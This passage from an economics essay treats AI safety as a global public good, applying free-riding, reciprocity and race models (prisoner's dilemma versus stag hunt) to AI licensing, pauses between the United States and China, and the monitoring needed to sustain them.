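The temptation to free-ride depends on how countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in the 1980s, and Scott Barrett later used them to explain why governments supply some global public goods and neglect others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply them to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report led by researchers at Oxford.

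Cutting carbon emissions depends on total effort. A tonne counts the same whoever cuts it, and one missing contributor barely changes the result, so countries are strongly tempted to free-ride. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because one country where the disease survives can reinfect the rest. A country gains nothing by leaving that work to others, but it also has no reason to be more careful than the least careful country. Deflecting an asteroid depends on a single best shot. If one country has enough at stake to pay for the mission, the others can free-ride without harm.

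Safety research is mostly a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to prove that an AI system will behave as intended, every developer can use it. Judging by the figures for Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion programme, the United States has enough at stake to pay for such research alone. Getting a country to share what it finds is harder. Blomquist and colleagues point out that understanding a model better can also help to make it more powerful, so a government may keep the discovery from its rivals. They think testing methods, shutdown mechanisms and accident response plans are easier to separate from work that makes AI more powerful than research on AI's goals is.

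Limits on training are closer to the weakest-link case. If a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone, restraint in ten countries achieves nothing once an eleventh trains that system. But nobody knows in advance which system that would be, so restraint by one country still lowers the risk. If five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 4.9 percent. It falls to 3.9 percent if one of them stops.

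Defence against misuse combines all three kinds of good. Someone who wants help making a virus will use the least protected model available, so safeguards on models are a weakest-link good. Each country's disease monitoring adds to the total, while a vaccine needs only one successful developer. When protection depends on the weakest link, a rich country can gain by paying for safeguards in a poorer one, as rich countries did through the ozone fund.

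A country that would gain from a public good even if it paid the whole cost belongs to what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers may be in this position on AI safety, but they warn that uncoordinated decisions by those powers could contribute to a race. They also caution that the label "global public good" can make safety sound like everybody's job, when a few companies and states create most of the danger.

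### Fewer countries than carbon, but more mobile work

The United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so halving its emissions would cut global emissions by only about 6 percent. AI development is far more concentrated. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, describes the United States and China as the two dominant actors and recommends keeping the supply chain for AI hardware concentrated so that governments can monitor it. If American developers accounted for 60 percent of the world's risk of AI catastrophe, an American rule that halved the risk they create would cut the world's risk by 30 percent.

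Some of that risk could reappear abroad, because a company can rent a data centre in another country more easily than it can move a steelworks. Blomquist and colleagues call developers' moves to places with lighter rules "regulatory flight". If 6 of the 30 percentage points reappeared abroad, the rule would remove only 24.

A country's rivals also gain more when it slows AI development than when it cuts carbon emissions. Cutting emissions may let competitors win some business in steel or cement, but slowing AI developers might give a rival a military lead. A domestic-only analysis should count any harm to residents from that lead against the precaution. In a global analysis, the rival's gain offsets some of that harm.

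### What a rival's response is worth

The formula Kotchen derived for carbon also works here. A precaution is worth its domestic benefit multiplied by 1 plus the reciprocity rate. The next table applies this formula to the AI licence, which is worth $34 billion to US residents if other countries do not respond. The last two columns show the net benefit to Americans of the original $60 billion licence and the cheaper $30 billion version.

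| Reciprocity rate | What other countries do | Benefit to US residents | Net, $60 billion licence | Net, $30 billion licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Lower the risk by as much again | $68 billion | +$8 billion | +$38 billion |
| 0 | Nothing different | $34 billion | −$26 billion | +$4 billion |
| −0.5 | Undo half of the reduction | $17 billion | −$43 billion | −$13 billion |
| −1 | Undo all of it | $0 | −$60 billion | −$30 billion |

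A rate of plus 1 means, for example, that China adopts an equally effective licence because the United States adopted one. A treaty with inspections could produce that response, as could a cheap and convincing safety test that Chinese officials decide to copy. If China would have adopted its licence anyway, the rate is zero, however similar the two licences are.

A rate of minus 0.5 could arise if developers moved part of their riskiest work abroad, or if foreign companies cut their own testing because they saw a chance to catch up. At minus 1, all the danger reappears, for instance because every company that fails the American test trains the same model in a country without a test. If the work moves to people less careful than the original developers, the rate can fall below minus 1, which means the licence makes Americans less safe.

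The domestic benefits justify the expensive licence only if the rate is at least about 0.76, but they justify the cheap one at rates as low as about minus 0.12. For the disaster that strikes mainly abroad, however, the domestic benefit is only $340 million, so the rate would have to be about 175 to justify spending $60 billion.

Giving foreigners standing does not solve the problem of a negative rate, because foreigners lose the same protection. At minus 0.5, the licence's worldwide benefit at income-scaled values falls from $134 billion to $67 billion. Its total cost is $75 billion, so it fails a global cost-benefit test unless other countries save at least $8 billion by relaxing their own precautions. At minus 1, nobody is safer, and the choice between a domestic and a global analysis no longer matters.

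Nobody has measured the rate for AI, and even its sign is uncertain. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows why with a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower makes 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower soon has less to learn and takes a year to close the six-month gap. This slowdown is a kind of automatic reciprocity, since it requires no decision by the follower's government. But a monthly ceiling on risk can have the opposite effect. It lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because it slows the leader late in the race, when catching up gives the follower very capable systems too. The 81 percent figure is an illustration based on assumptions about how quickly a follower would catch up, not a measurement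 of China's dependence on American research.

### Races between companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies in this race face much the same incentives as countries. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts more of those resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

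In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why companies keep racing once the market passes a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had competed, so the company may as well try to win. The same reasoning could apply to a government that thinks its rival will build the dangerous system anyway.

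The model also gives some reason for optimism about reciprocity. If one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one company slows slightly, its rivals' response depends on how many companies are competing and how much they stand to win. With two companies, the other always slows as well. With three, the others slow only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each company would have without it, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times that amount. Otherwise they speed up. Even when rivals do slow down, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

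Gan also separates two reasons why companies race. Each ignores the harm its work could do to the others, and each wants to take the prize from them. In his example, three racing companies have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe:

| What changes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger its own research adds | 33% |
| Companies no longer gain by finishing first | 12% |
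| One rule sets the best common speed for all of them | 6% |

*The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario, not a forecast.*

A government that counted foreign deaths but still wanted to beat its rivals would resemble the companies in the second row. Counting those deaths would make it more careful, but in this example ending the contest would have a larger effect. How much larger depends on Gan's assumptions about the prize and the danger, and the contest explains less of the problem when the starting risk is lower.

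### RAND's race between two states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries that each choose between developing AGI carefully and racing, which is faster but neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets a benefit of A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same approach, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is careful, its chance falls to x. If either country races, both suffer a loss of c, which represents the danger of accidents, misuse or war.

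A country facing a careful rival gains by racing if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the value of a better chance of coming first. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 20 percent chance of coming first against a racing one. The left side is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows one country's payoff when the shared loss is 10 and when it is 40.

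| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 10: be careful | 60 | 26 |
| Loss of 10: race | 74 | 50 |
| Loss of 40: be careful | 60 | −4 |
| Loss of 40: race | 44 | 20 |

With a loss of 10, each country does better to race whatever its rival does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in Kotchen's example of two countries and carbon. With a loss of 40, a country does better to be careful if its rival is careful, and to race if its rival races. This is a coordination game, in which both countries can settle on being careful but can also get stuck racing.

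The RAND researchers' model shows how much standing could matter, although they do not discuss it. A prize that one country takes from another cancels out in an analysis that counts both equally, leaving only the shared loss. A country that gave its rival's people full standing would therefore never start a race. With a loss of 10, even a country that gives its rival's gains and losses only 41 percent of the weight of its own prefers to be careful when the rival is careful. But if the rival is already racing, the country will race too at any weight below 100 percent.

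That last result depends on the strong assumption that the shared loss is the same whether one country races or both do, which means a country cannot make itself safer by holding back alone. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. They also assume that both governments agree about the risks, which seems unlikely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) replaces the choice between two speeds with a gradual one, in which each extra month of safety research improves the odds that a state's system will be safe.

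In another version of the RAND model, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and if careful development brings good returns in the meantime. As in Kotchen's model of repeated climate talks, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating, but only if countries can detect the cheating.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

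Many people argue that a country has to race regardless of what its rivals do. The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash, a more recent critic of AI restraint, argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor model, because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superhuman AI is itself the dangerous act. In his view, a country that stops has no way to retaliate if its rival succeeds, so stopping makes sense only if disaster is much more likely than not.

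*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both and replies that they have not considered how bad the disaster would be. In its model, the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If neither side builds, nothing happens. Building while the rival holds back is worthwhile only if:

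q < W ÷ (W + D)

If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it, meaning that each side prefers to stop if the other stops. Ash's threshold of 50 percent applies only if the disaster is no worse for a country than winning is good.

A rough domestic-only calculation puts the threshold well below 50 percent. At $10 million each, the lives of all US residents are worth about $3,400 trillion. The threshold would be about 9 percent if winning were worth ten years of American output, and about 1 percent if it were worth one year's. The value per life is less reliable for losses this large, but the calculation shows that a government could prefer a mutual halt even if it counted only its own residents. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates, 5 and 10 percent,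 fall on either side of the 9 percent threshold.

Some people who fear disaster argue that a country should stop even if its rival continues. The essay's main model does not support this, because it assumes that only the first AI to arrive matters, and the rival's could cause the same disaster. The conclusion changes if each country's AI could cause a disaster separately, a possibility the author raises when replying to comments. If the two risks are independent and the disaster is again nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should stop whatever its rival does once the risk from each system exceeds about 11 percent. The case for stopping alone depends on whether a second developer adds much danger, which is also the most important assumption in RAND's model.

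### Replies to the stag-hunt argument

One reply is that leaders may value winning far more than the essay supposes. A commenter points out that a ruler might hope for a vastly longer life from advanced AI, which could make the gain from winning nearly as large as the loss from disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If leaders value winning enough, the race is a prisoner's dilemma even at that risk.

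The fear of losing changes how much each side must trust the other, but not the threshold. With a 20 percent risk of a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to stop. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, that minimum rises to 71 percent.

Trust is also central to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two companies advance until they choose to stop for good. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, they stop in time to avoid an otherwise certain disaster. If they learn of those decisions too slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes. The same happens if each thinks the other is probably reckless enough never to stop. Faster detection can make things worse at moderate levels of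 trust, because each company then prefers to wait until the other has stopped.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which companies can pause and restart while safety research catches up. At low risk, the companies only race. At intermediate risk, they may race or restrain themselves, and at high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their most advanced systems for a while. Fudenberg and Koh think both models might apply to the United States and China, although the companies in them care about profits and have no military concerns.

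The heads of two leading AI companies have expressed preferences that fit a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are not binding, and they come from executives rather than governments.

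The essay is probably right that governments should not assume a prisoner's dilemma, especially if they take seriously risks of 10 percent or more. But the practical difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt is smaller than the title suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs inspections and a credible punishment. In a stag hunt, it can work without the punishment, but each side still needs good evidence that the other has stopped.

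### How long an agreement could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates what a verified pause might achieve and how long it could hold. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe in his example is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. The leader can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a 12-month joint pause without an agreement. Beyond 12 months, the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone, so a longer pause requires both countries to take part. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent.

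These figures rest on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries once either completes the most dangerous stage of development. If each country has to get through that stage separately, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent. Much of the remaining danger then comes from the follower, whose safety research Gan assumes to be half as productive.

Gan treats the decision to cheat as a prisoner's dilemma and asks how much monitoring would prevent it. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of catching the lagging country in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But computers keep improving during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. A secret programme begun at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, while one begun two years later would need less than 6. The countries therefore need more and more monitoring,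 and after about 19 months it costs more than they gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it makes agreement impossible.

The exact dates depend on invented payoffs, but the mechanism is plausible and important for any long pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years. *The Closing Window* recommends preparing early by tracking AI hardware and exchanging information about large data centres and the abilities of unreleased systems. The exchange would also help each government judge how the other was responding to its rules.

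### Do governments wait for their rivals?

There is little direct evidence that governments make their AI rules depend on what rivals do, although American officials often mention competition. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership, as did the Commerce Department when it abandoned its export rule that year. Neither statement shows that the United States would have regulated more strictly if China had done so.

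The most recent test came in September 2026, when Amodei called for companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of several other American companies supported him. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

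Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model of companies, safety requirements without a speed limit lose some of their effect because companies respond by racing faster. Even so, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent.

Fear of China could explain why the accord does not limit speed, but so could the companies' own interests or doubts about whether a limit would work. A rule with an explicit condition would provide better evidence. For example, Congress could pass a licensing law that took effect only when China adopted a comparable one, and China's response would show whether it was willing to match American restraint. The condition would suit the $60 billion licence, which Americans should not want unless others respond. It could be a mistake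 for the $30 billion licence, because if China refused but did nothing to offset an American licence, Americans would forgo a precaution worth $4 billion more to them than it cost.
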